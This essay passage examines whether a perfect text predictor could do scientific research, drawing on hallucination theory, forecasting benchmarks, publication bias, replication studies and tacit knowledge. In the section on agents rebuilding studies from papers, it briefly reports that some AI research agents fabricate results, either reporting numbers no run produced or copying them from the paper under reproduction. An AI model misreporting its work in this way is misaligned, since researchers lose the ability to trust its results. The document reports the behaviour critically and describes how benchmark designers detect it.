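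This result favours the reply, if it carries over to language. Research reasoning is much rarer in text than the ordinary reasoning it might build on, so a model would learn the simpler skills before it saw many examples that combine them. Minniti and colleagues conjecture that natural language has this structure, with rare routines, such as finding a particular kind of bug in a program, building on widely used ones, such as recognising a noun phrase. But their experiments used small artificial tasks.

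Research may draw on the same skills as ordinary text, but that doesn't show how much of research lies in combining them. A model may know statistics, the biology of a protein and the conventions of clinical trials, and still fail to infer that together they rule out an explanation everyone in the field accepts. If ordinary text seldom calls for that kind of step, the model has to learn it from the rare tokens that do. In the orbit experiment, once a network predicted the planets' positions well, training didn't push it to learn the force law. A language model might likewise learn the ordinary skills but not how to combine them. Whether it does has to be tested, because average loss can't show it.

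### A direct measurement

Researchers could measure the loss on research-relevant tokens. They would need papers published after the models' training cutoff, so that the models couldn't have memorised the findings. To locate the tokens, they could run a strong predictor over each paper twice, once as published and once with a short statement of the finding added at the start. Tokens whose loss drops sharply in the second run depend on the finding. Experts would then remove cases where the model had only copied a phrase from the statement.

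The test would then use a family of base models of different sizes, such as Pythia, and compare their losses on the marked tokens with their losses on the other tokens in the same papers. If both losses fell together as the models grew, average loss would be a reasonable guide to research-relevant prediction. If the loss on the marked tokens fell more slowly, the objection about averages would be right, at least for models of those sizes. The same models should also attempt a research task that can be done with text alone, such as finding an error in an unpublished proof. Their prompts should include solved examples, which helped base models a lot in the fruit-grid experiments.

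This would need little data. A hundred papers with ten marked tokens each give 1,000 tokens. If the loss on these tokens falls by 3 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the measured average is accurate to about 0.1 nats. If such tokens make up 1 in 100,000 of all text, measuring the same improvement in the average loss over all text, with an uncertainty of a third of the effect, would take a test set of roughly 2.5 billion tokens.

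A high loss on the marked tokens would be harder to interpret, because the loss on an experimental result may be irreducible. Mathematics papers largely avoid this problem, so they are a better place to begin. For experimental papers, researchers could put the raw data before the text and measure the loss on the paper's conclusions. This would test whether the model can interpret results it could not have predicted.

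## What a predictor produces when it writes a paper: checkable proofs and invented data

A perfect predictor of journal articles can write a paper by sampling the title, methods, results and conclusions one token at a time. On average, its papers are as good as those in the journals. Each paper is almost certainly a new text, but whether it contains a new finding depends on the subject. In mathematics the proof on the page is the finding, while findings in medicine come from studying patients, which the predictor has not done.

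### Proofs and programs

A reader can check a proof without knowing how it came about, so a valid proof in a sampled paper establishes its theorem just as a mathematician's would. Sampled proofs are valid as often as published ones. The invalid ones mostly have gaps of the kind that referees miss, because journals reject papers when referees notice a gap. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, would catch these gaps, so anyone who had one could sample repeatedly and keep only the proofs that passed.

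Papers about algorithms are a mixed case, because a reader can run the algorithm on the page, but a table of its running times reports runs on a particular machine, and a predictor that sampled the table didn't run anything. The reader can replace the invented times with real ones in an afternoon, whereas in most sciences replacing an invented table means doing the experiment.

### Results without a measurement

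Suppose researchers test 1,000 new treatments, 300 of which work, and every trial gets the right answer. Journals prefer positive results, so they publish all 300 successes but only 33 of the 700 failures. Of the 333 published papers, 90% report success.

Someone then gives a perfect predictor of such papers a title and methods for each treatment, with no hint of whether the treatment works, and has it generate the rest. Since 90% of published papers report success, about 900 of the 1,000 generated papers do too.

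| Treatments | Number tested | Published trials | Published trials reporting success | Sampled papers reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 300 | 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Don't work | 700 | 33 | 0 | 630 |
| All | 1,000 | 333 | 300 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Published and sampled papers both report success 90% of the time, so nobody could tell the two sets apart by reading them. All of the published successes are true, but 630 of the 900 sampled successes (70%) are false.

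Let W be whether a treatment works, E the earlier text that the predictor has to go on, T the real paper and T′ the sampled one. Perfect prediction means that T′ has the same distribution as T, given E. It doesn't mean that the pair (T′, W) has the same distribution as the pair (T, W). The real paper depends on W because somebody ran a trial. The sampled paper depends only on E and on random numbers that have nothing to do with the treatment. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

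I(W; T′) ≤ I(W; E)

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A trial that is always right would supply 0.61 nats about a treatment with a 30% chance of working. In the example, the earlier text contains nothing about the individual treatment, so the sampled paper supplies zero.

If earlier papers include a promising pilot study, the predictor will report success more often for that treatment, so the sampled paper will carry some information, but no more than the pilot study and the other earlier text do. Sampling 100 papers that each describe 200 patients only gives a more exact estimate of the odds that the predictor reports success, not evidence from 20,000 patients.

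The limit is on information, not computation, so it doesn't affect proofs, whose validity the axioms already determine. It doesn't affect some experiments either. In principle, a predictor with unlimited computing power could calculate the boiling point of a simple liquid from the quantum mechanics in textbooks, but it couldn't calculate how many patients in a particular trial will relapse.

The predictor's probabilities are a better guide to the result of an unrun experiment than its samples are. Suppose the measured size of an effect has a variance of σ² given the earlier text. The mean of the predictor's distribution then has a mean squared error of σ² as an estimate of the measurement, while a single sample has a mean squared error of 2σ², because the sample and the real measurement vary independently around the same mean.

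Even the predictor's probabilities can mislead a user who asks the wrong question. In the example, 0.90 is the correct probability that a published paper will report success, but the probability that the treatment works is 0.30. To get 0.30 from the predictor, a user would have to ask for a document that would exist whatever the result, such as an entry in a registry that records every trial. The predictor could then give the right probability, provided that its training text included such registries.

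### Why calibrated predictors state falsehoods

A predictor that repeated only findings it had already seen would not invent any, but it would predict less well, because real documents keep reporting new findings. Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this observation into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

They assume ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors and each document states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody can work them out from other facts. The model is calibrated, which here means that the pieces of information it generates with a probability of, say, one in a million each appear, on average, in about one in a million real statements.

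The important quantity is the missing mass, the share of future statements whose facts don't appear in the training text. Statisticians estimate it by the share of training statements whose facts appear exactly once. If 20% of the facts in the training text appeared only once, about 20% of the next batch will probably be new. A calibrated model therefore has to spend about 20% of its output on facts it hasn't seen, and it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods of the same form. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

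rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, 20% of facts seen once, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and perfect calibration, at least 19% of the model's statements are false. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result more simply: under the theorem's assumptions, the rate of falsehoods is roughly equal to the missing mass.

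The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic or anything else that follows from rules, and it is weak for facts that people repeat. Kalai and Vempala point out that an article's title usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although real models do.

Findings also vary in how often they appear in text. Reviews and textbooks repeat the famous ones, but a measurement of how strongly one compound binds to one protein may appear in only one paper. If a quarter of such measurements appear only once, a calibrated model that generates them will get about a quarter wrong. The main findings of new papers are an extreme case, since nearly all of them are missing from earlier text. If they were as arbitrary as what someone ate for lunch, nearly all the main findings in papers sampled from the model would be false. But scientists can often partly work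 out a result from what they already know, and to that extent the theorem doesn't apply.

The bound doesn't apply to a predictor whose probabilities match the real frequency of every statement. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, real text contains only truths, so such a predictor would never state a falsehood. They note that it may be impossible to learn, since learning it would require knowing in advance what everyone ate for lunch. A predictor with the right odds given earlier text lacks this information, so the bound applies to it.

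*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why ordinary training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model could lower its loss by scaling its higher probabilities up or down, training would make that change. A model that never states falsehoods must therefore be miscalibrated, but the paper argues that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to admit ignorance, but a perfect predictor of papers would almost never do so in a results section, because authors almost never do.

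### Forecasting results in neuroscience and social science

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the most relevant early test of how well base models can predict new results from earlier text. The benchmark uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a different result, for instance by swapping "increases" and "decreases", and left the background and methods unchanged. The model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure that rises with the average loss per token.

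Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% on the same pairs of abstracts. The neuroscientists' accuracy rose only to 66.2% on the answers where they rated their own expertise highest. Base models did slightly better than versions trained further for conversation. Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the abstracts, and abstracts from early 2023 were no easier than later ones.

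BrainBench uses perplexity over the whole abstract, including any sentences after the result, so it measures how well a result fits everything around it, which isn't quite forecasting. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well. This is less surprising than it sounds, because by the chain rule a perfect predictor gives a text the same total probability from either end. The models did use the context, since they performed much worse when they saw only the altered passages. But choosing between two results that somebody else wrote is easier than forecasting one.

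*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, then estimated each effect by comparing the simulated responses between conditions. Across 476 effects, the estimates correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, as good as human forecasters or better. The 2026 version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlations stayed high for studies that weren't public at GPT-4's training cutoff. They were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts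 on a single large experiment.

A high correlation means the forecasts rank the effects well, but the sizes can still be wrong. The 2026 version found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the sizes. *Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 to simulate the participants of 154 psychological experiments. The simulations produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original studies had found none. This resembles the sampled trials that nearly always report success, but it could also happen if the simulated participants varied less than real people.

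### Keeping the answers out of the training text

A forecasting test is only meaningful if the model hasn't already read the results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers, so the model could have remembered some of the results.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, cites evidence that models told to ignore everything after a certain date still use later knowledge and recall memorised values. Its developers therefore used only papers that first appeared after June 2026 and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

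A test may also be contaminated by training data even if scores don't fall after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found no fall on questions a language model had written from scientific papers, but a visible fall on fill-in-the-blank questions taken word for word from the same papers. A model can therefore have seen a paper even if its scores on reworded questions don't show it.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of 79 AI benchmark results immediately after researchers posted the results, before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5 with web search had an average error of 14.1, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average, and its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.78.

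The cleanest method is to run new experiments. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), expert researchers implemented unpublished ideas, spending about 103 hours on each. The forecasting system picked the better method in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence of skill.

### Recent forecasting tests

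Four tests from 2026 use stronger models and better controls. All of them prompt models that have had further training, so they don't measure base models directly.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that experts wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials. The studies' results first became public in 2026, after the cutoff of each model she tested on them.

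The other two tests concern machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight old competition tasks, then asked five models to predict each new score. The experiments were new, but the competitions are public and the models may know what tends to work in them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models the earlier experiments in a project and their scores, then asked them to predict the scores of further experiments in that project. The tasks were unpublished.

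| Test | Forecasts | Best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | 405 questions on natural science | 26% correct | About 20% for experts |
| Vivalt | 862 treatment effects | Mean squared error of 0.021 | 0.035 for the average of the other papers |
| Bansal and colleagues | 269 changes in score | 49% of variance explained | 0% for no skill |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 1,173 scores | Error of about 0.41 | 0.61 for repeating the last score |

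In natural science, neither the models nor the experts could predict most results, but the experts knew which ones they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they judged least predictable to about 80% on those they judged most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported. A perfect predictor would not have this fault, because its probabilities would be right by definition. The fault may also come partly from asking models to rate their own confidence. On BrainBench, where Luo and colleagues took confidence from the models' probabilities, confident answers were more often correct. Vivalt also found that the ranges her models gave for treatment effects contained the true result about as often as they should.

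Vivalt got her best results from GPT-6 Astra, whose median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On the questions with known standard errors, its mean squared error was 0.0145 after she subtracted the trials' own sampling noise. A simple trial with n people in each of two groups has an error variance of about 2/n on this scale, so the forecast was about as accurate as a trial with 138 people in each group. The equivalence is rough, since a few papers account for much of the error, but it means a forecast could replace a very small trial and not a large one.

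Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study by Bansal and colleagues, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. The share of variance its predictions explained ranged from 39% for identifying dog breeds to 94% for classifying toxic comments. The researchers conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because the line they fitted to predicted against actual changes has a slope below 1 (0.61 for Opus 5.5).

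That conclusion is doubtful. A forecaster that makes the best use of incomplete information should have a slope below 1 on this plot, equal to the share of variance it explains, which is 0.49 for Opus 5.5. Fitting the line in the other direction gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was on average about a fifth smaller. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models, so by this measure all five overestimate changes.

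Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated how much of the error no forecaster could remove. They reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and calculated that a forecaster that knew the true average score would still have an error of 0.21. The best models have therefore closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this minimum, which resembles the irreducible loss in text prediction.

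### When instruments supply the results

A real measurement gives the predictor information that the earlier text didn't contain. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of reporting success for one that doesn't. If a treatment has a 30% chance of working, a reported success raises that chance to 87%, and a reported failure lowers it to 8%. A predictor that receives the trial's data can use these probabilities to write the discussion section, and the data-processing inequality no longer limits it to what people knew before the trial.

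Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a partial measurement helps in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They gave models the settings, the code and the first 20% of the curve from 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and a curve-fitting program with no information about the experiment scored 0.62. On noisy curves from reinforcement learning, they scored 0.43 and 0.13, so knowledge of the experiment helped more there. All the methods lost most of their skill on runs with few recorded points. Adding the records of related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, but a programming environment and literature search helped little.

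In Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment, a model directs a whole series of measurements. The model being tested only describes experiments in words, and a second model runs them on a real processor and reports the scores. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks had fast and reliable scoring, which much research lacks. On versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring, the two models tested were roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. These models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how well a base model would direct research.

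Predictions can also reduce the number of participants a real experiment needs. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's prediction of each participant's outcome to adjust the analysis of a trial. Randomisation keeps the estimated effect unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make the estimate more precise. If the predictions explain a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about a fifth fewer participants for the same precision.

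## How much of the research process is written down

Training rewards a predictor for matching what people wrote, but researchers write down only part of what they do. A model could predict finished papers perfectly without seeing a description of a failed experiment. How much it can learn about doing research depends on how much of the process is recorded in text that a developer can obtain, and on how much of the rest it can infer.

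### What each stage leaves behind

Suppose a biologist spends three years on the mouse study from the earlier example. She argues with colleagues over lunch about which protein to study, and drops two ideas. She applies for a grant, then loses eight months to a protocol that produces no tumours. A friend at another university tells her how he keeps the same cells alive, and she changes her supplier. The experiment then works, and she tries three analyses. Her paper describes only the last four months and one of the analyses.

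Most of these stages leave some text, but little of it is public.

| Stage | Text it typically leaves | Is the text public? | What could reach a training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Emails, notes, grant proposals | Rarely | The paper's introduction, written afterwards |
| Design | Protocols, ethics applications, registered plans | Sometimes | Registries and methods sections |
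| Failed attempts | Notebook entries, log files, abandoned code | Almost never | Some theses and forum posts |
| Troubleshooting | Messages to colleagues and suppliers, code changes | Often for software, seldom for laboratory work | Help forums and code repositories |
| Analysis | Scripts, spreadsheets, discarded plots | Partly | Shared code and the analysis that the authors kept |
| Interpretation | Drafts, referees' reports, replies | Partly | Discussion sections and published reviews |
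| Writing up | Successive drafts | The last one, and sometimes preprints | The paper, unless a paywall or copyright prevents it |

Research on a computer leaves more text than research at a lab bench, since commands and error messages are already text. The public text used to train a model therefore contains many more examples of people debugging programs than of people rescuing failing cell cultures.

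A perfect predictor of everything people have written would also have to predict the notebooks and private emails that record the research process. No developer has all of that text. Papers are the main record of research in the text that developers can get.

### Medawar's case against the scientific paper

The biologist Peter Medawar, who won a Nobel Prize in 1960, thought that papers are a misleading as well as incomplete record of research. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), he accepted that papers generally get the facts right but argued that they misrepresent the thinking that led to the work. In the standard format, scientists review earlier work, describe their methods, list their results without comment, and wait until the discussion to ask what the results might mean. This suggests that they gathered observations with no expectations and then drew a conclusion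 from them.

Medawar argued that nobody works this way. A scientist starts with a guess, and the guess determines which experiments to do and which observations are relevant. He wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that hypotheses come to them "along uncharted by-ways of thought". In *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014), who date the talk to 1963, say his main concern was that authors lacked room to discuss the thinking behind their experiments.

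For a perfect predictor, the guesses missing from a paper matter more than the order of its parts. Someone learning to choose the next experiment needs to know what the researchers expected, what else they considered and why they rejected it. A predictor that samples a paper in the standard format writes the same tidy account that human authors do and leaves out the same information.

Medawar said he was exaggerating somewhat and left the evidence to later speakers. Many papers now state a hypothesis in the introduction, but readers usually can't tell whether the authors had it before they saw the data.

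### Missing methods in cancer biology

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, measured how much of the information needed to repeat an experiment is missing from methods sections. Between 2013 and 2020, their Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. The team drafted protocols from the papers, asked the original authors to fill the gaps, and submitted the protocols for peer review before starting laboratory work.

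| What the team found | Experiments |
|---|---|
| The paper alone was enough to design a protocol | 0 of 193 |
| Data needed to calculate the size of the effect were public | 4 of 193 |
| The original authors were extremely or very helpful | 79 of 193 |
| The reviewed protocol worked without changes | 25 of the 76 started |
| The team completed the experiment | 50 of 193 |

Some papers lacked only minor details, such as a chemical's catalogue number. In the worst cases, the team couldn't tell how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, or on which days to take measurements.

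Often the missing details had been written down but not published. In one case, the original authors supplied the mice's strain numbers and ages, the injection procedure, a detailed microscopy protocol and the raw data. They also shared an assay they had left out of the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures. But another request for details got the reply that "a standard procedure was used", and for 32% of the experiments the authors gave no help or didn't answer.

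Even complete protocols that experts had reviewed often failed in the laboratory. In one experiment, the mice developed the disease but didn't produce the light signal that the team needed to track it, so the team selected cells that glowed more brightly and ran a pilot study to find a new schedule. The original laboratory's records might not have helped, since the same procedure may behave differently elsewhere. Differences in hands-on skill can also contribute.

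The team also dropped experiments because of costs, delays and materials it couldn't obtain, so the count of 50 completed experiments exaggerates the effect of missing text. A failed repetition might also mean that the original result was wrong. The finding that no paper contained a full protocol doesn't have these problems, although it covers only one field and papers that are now more than a decade old.

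### Studies that nobody writes up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, counted studies that produced no paper. They used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They searched for a paper from each of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers when they couldn't find one.

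| Result, as the researchers described it | Share of the 221 studies | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Supported all or most hypotheses | 41% | About 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | About 50% |
| Supported few or no hypotheses (null) | 22% | 20% |

By these figures, null results made up 22% of the studies but only about 9% of the published ones. A perfect predictor of the published papers would therefore report null results less than half as often as the researchers got them.

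In the example of the 1,000 treatments, journals rejected the failures. In TESS, most of the loss happened before submission. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so collecting more papers and drafts wouldn't recover them. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication.

Twenty-six researchers explained in detail to Franco and colleagues why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

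A public registry of studies can correct the odds, as in the earlier example, but it wouldn't show why an idea failed or what the researchers would try next. The TESS count also omits pilot studies and designs that researchers abandoned before applying, and the proposals aren't public. The sample covers only survey experiments, though Franco and colleagues think publication bias is probably at least as severe in the rest of social science.

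### Rebuilding a study from its paper

Trying to rebuild a study from its paper can also show how much of the study the paper conveys. Researchers now do this with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. These agents have generally been trained with reinforcement learning, so their scores don't measure what base models can do, but their failures help show what papers leave out.

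*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch. One of each paper's original authors helped write a list of requirements for grading the attempts, with 8,316 requirements across all the papers. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

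Starace and colleagues barred agents from using the original researchers' code, but they note that it wouldn't have earned a perfect score anyway because it was often incomplete or contained bugs. So even published code may not be a full record of what researchers did.

Later tests differ in how much they give the agent. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and grouped them by what their authors had released. The table also includes *PRBench* (2026), which uses physics papers, and the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, an older test whose recent scores come from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

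| Test | What the agent could use | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Paper and authors' clarifications | 21% of requirements, by weight |
| PRBench | Physics paper | None of 30 tasks fully reproduced |
| RECLAIM | Paper and data, no code | 15% of papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code and data, no trained model | 27% of papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
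| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Paper's code repository | 78% of tasks |

The scores measure different things, so only the three from RECLAIM are roughly comparable. They also go out of date quickly. The best score on those CORE-Bench tasks was 21% in 2024, and the test's maintainers declared it solved after a model from late 2025 reached 78%.

Some apparent successes may be fabricated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that report numbers no run produced, or copy them from the paper they are supposed to reproduce. The better tests guard against this. Starace and colleagues ran each submission again on a clean machine, and Salunkhe and colleagues graded the logs and outputs instead of the agents' own reports.

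### Missing information and missing skill

An agent can fail because the paper leaves something out or because the agent isn't good enough. RECLAIM's scores are lower for papers with less released material, which suggests that missing information matters. But the three groups contain different papers, and an agent without the code has more work to do as well as less information. Each agent also tried each paper only once.

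The same test is good evidence that the agents lack skill. Even with the code, the data and the trained model, the best agent failed on 59% of the papers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished early. On PRBench, agents often identified the right method and then made a small error in a formula. In one task, the agent left out a factor of i, the square root of −1, and the program returned no usable numbers.

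PaperBench reduces the problem of missing information by giving agents the authors' clarifications. On the three papers that both people and o1 attempted, people with the same material scored higher, so part of o1's shortfall there was due to a lack of skill, though the people could also take weeks over the work. The people scored 41.4%, but they too had limited time and computing power, so their lost points don't show that the papers left out necessary information.

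In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed one results figure at a time from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, and asked agents to recreate it by running a small version of the experiment within an hour. They used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to direct a stronger coding agent. The trained model beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training. All the agents had the same papers and internet access, so the difference can't be due to the information available. An automatic judge scored the results, and it agreed only weakly with human experts, although the experts also agreed weakly with one another.

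The two causes are hard to separate in one study of astronomy papers. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), agents retraced 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and a human expert reviewed the problems they found. Eleven of the papers left unspecified at least one choice needed to get from the data to the published number.

Wang and colleagues examined a fourteenth paper more closely. It reports that a group of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way has a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). The agents found that the paper's methods left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct a known error in the measured distances. These choices allowed twelve analyses. The team ran all twelve and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, with only one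 close to 2.7.

The matching analysis used the distance correction, whose value was in the paper. The agents had read it but hadn't realised that it should affect the later calculation. An experienced astronomer might have applied it automatically. The missing step was therefore partly written down, but the agents lacked the background to use it.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because twelve evenly spaced estimates across that range would be about 0.12 apart, and one of them would fall within about 0.06 of almost any published value. The correction appears in the paper, which is a better reason to believe that the authors applied it. Wang and colleagues' own methods section had placeholders where the model names and number of runs should have been, so their study would also be hard to repeat exactly.

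### Records outside the paper

Some of the process that papers omit survives in other documents.

| Record | What it can recover | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebooks | Failed runs, settings, the order of events | Reasons that seemed obvious at the time; most notebooks are private |
| Code histories | Changes to a program and sometimes the reasons | Ideas that nobody coded, and often the results of each run |
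| Forums | Common faults and how people fixed them | Faults that people solved alone or by asking a colleague |
| Peer reviews and replies | Doubts, rival explanations, extra experiments | Almost everything before submission |
| Preprint versions | Claims that authors added, weakened or dropped | Work before the first version |

Peer reviews can show how researchers' judgement changes once they know the results. The cancer project published its protocols and final reports with the reviewers' comments. In one replication, reviewers accepted substitute cell lines in the protocol without objection, but when the results differed from the original study, reviewers gave the substitution as a possible reason. The project also published one experiment's failed first attempt, along with the pilot study and modified version that followed. Training on such documents would expose a predictor to troubleshooting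 that ordinary papers omit. They are slow to produce, though, as the project took an average of 197 weeks from choosing a paper to finishing peer review of the replication.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tested how much of what a paper leaves out an agent can recover from related work. Their system first looked at the code of the papers that each machine-learning paper cited. It then wrote a program, ran it and corrected it using the errors and results. Finally, it looked for practices common to a wider group of similar papers, such as a usual way of preparing data. Across 40 papers, the performance of the resulting programs differed from that of the official code by an average of 10.04%.

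This is good evidence that many details missing from one paper are present in others. But Li and colleagues count an omitted detail only if it can be recovered from their full set of sources, so their result doesn't measure how many details are permanently lost. They also excluded papers without official code, which they needed for comparison. And running the program provides observations that a predictor can't get by reading.

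Falck and colleagues found that every agent did worse on more recent papers. They suggest that the training text contains less about newer work, which would fit the idea that other writers gradually supply what a paper left out. Newer papers also tend to use more computing power, which makes it harder to design faithful small versions of their experiments.

### Inferring what nobody wrote

Supporters of the hidden-cause argument can reply that an unwritten step is one more hidden cause, which a predictor can infer from the words it affected. Let m be the missing detail. Then

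P(m | paper) ∝ P(m) × P(paper | m)

Suppose a paper doesn't give the number of cells injected into each mouse. In similar studies, 80% of researchers inject a million cells and 20% inject half a million. The paper reports that the tumours took five weeks to appear, which happens in 20% of experiments with a million cells and 80% of those with half a million. Given this result, a million and half a million are equally likely, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. The predictor has learned something about an unwritten step, but it can't be sure which number the researchers used.

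A model cannot infer an unwritten detail from published papers if the detail has no effect on what they say. Suppose an experiment produces tumours only in mice older than eight weeks, no paper mentions age, and laboratories that use younger mice get no tumours and publish nothing. The published papers then all describe successes with older mice, so nothing in them varies with age. A perfect predictor of those papers could write a convincing methods section without ever learning why another laboratory's experiment with younger mice failed.

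Missing methods and unpublished failures therefore make each other worse. A predictor could have compared the failures with the successes if the laboratories that failed had published the ages of their mice. It could at least have copied the successful laboratories' practice if they had stated the age. A predictor with enough knowledge of biology might still suspect that the mice's age mattered, but it would need evidence from elsewhere.

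AI developers could collect more of this evidence by buying private notebooks and code histories, or by paying researchers to record their work as they do it. A recording of the biologist's three years would include the failed protocol and the two rejected analyses. It would miss the idea she dismissed on the way home, and perhaps her friend's advice, unless she described them aloud. New recordings also wouldn't capture the work behind papers that already exist.

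Agents produce such records as a by-product. Wang and colleagues' system logged every dataset, program and parameter choice in all twelve analyses, including the eleven that didn't match. This is a much fuller account than most papers give, but it covers an agent's work on a problem whose answer was already published. It doesn't include the questions the original astronomers considered before choosing this one.

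## Skills that researchers have but do not put into words

The biologist with the mouse study could record every failed protocol and rejected analysis and still leave out the part of her knowledge that she can't explain. Tacit knowledge is what people know and use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Sceptics argue that research depends on it and that a text predictor therefore can't learn to do research, however well it predicts.

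The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, but they learn to recognise a disease by examining patients under a teacher's guidance. Polanyi also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

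People's writing can contain traces of a skill that they can't put into words. Few English speakers could explain why they say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", but their writing follows the pattern, and language models have learned it from that writing. So a predictor can learn a skill that nobody has described if people exercise it in writing. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Budding's recent philosophical argument that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in the sense of internal structure that systematically guides what they do. The harder cases are skills that people exercise with their hands or eyes, or in conversation.

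### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists pass on their skills. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds and stresses that they usually occur together.

| Kind | Why it is not in words | Example | Could more text supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone kept it secret, or didn't realise that others needed it | An unmentioned detail of an apparatus | Yes, once somebody writes it down |
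| Somatic | People can't describe what their bodies do | Balancing on a bicycle | A description, but not the ability |
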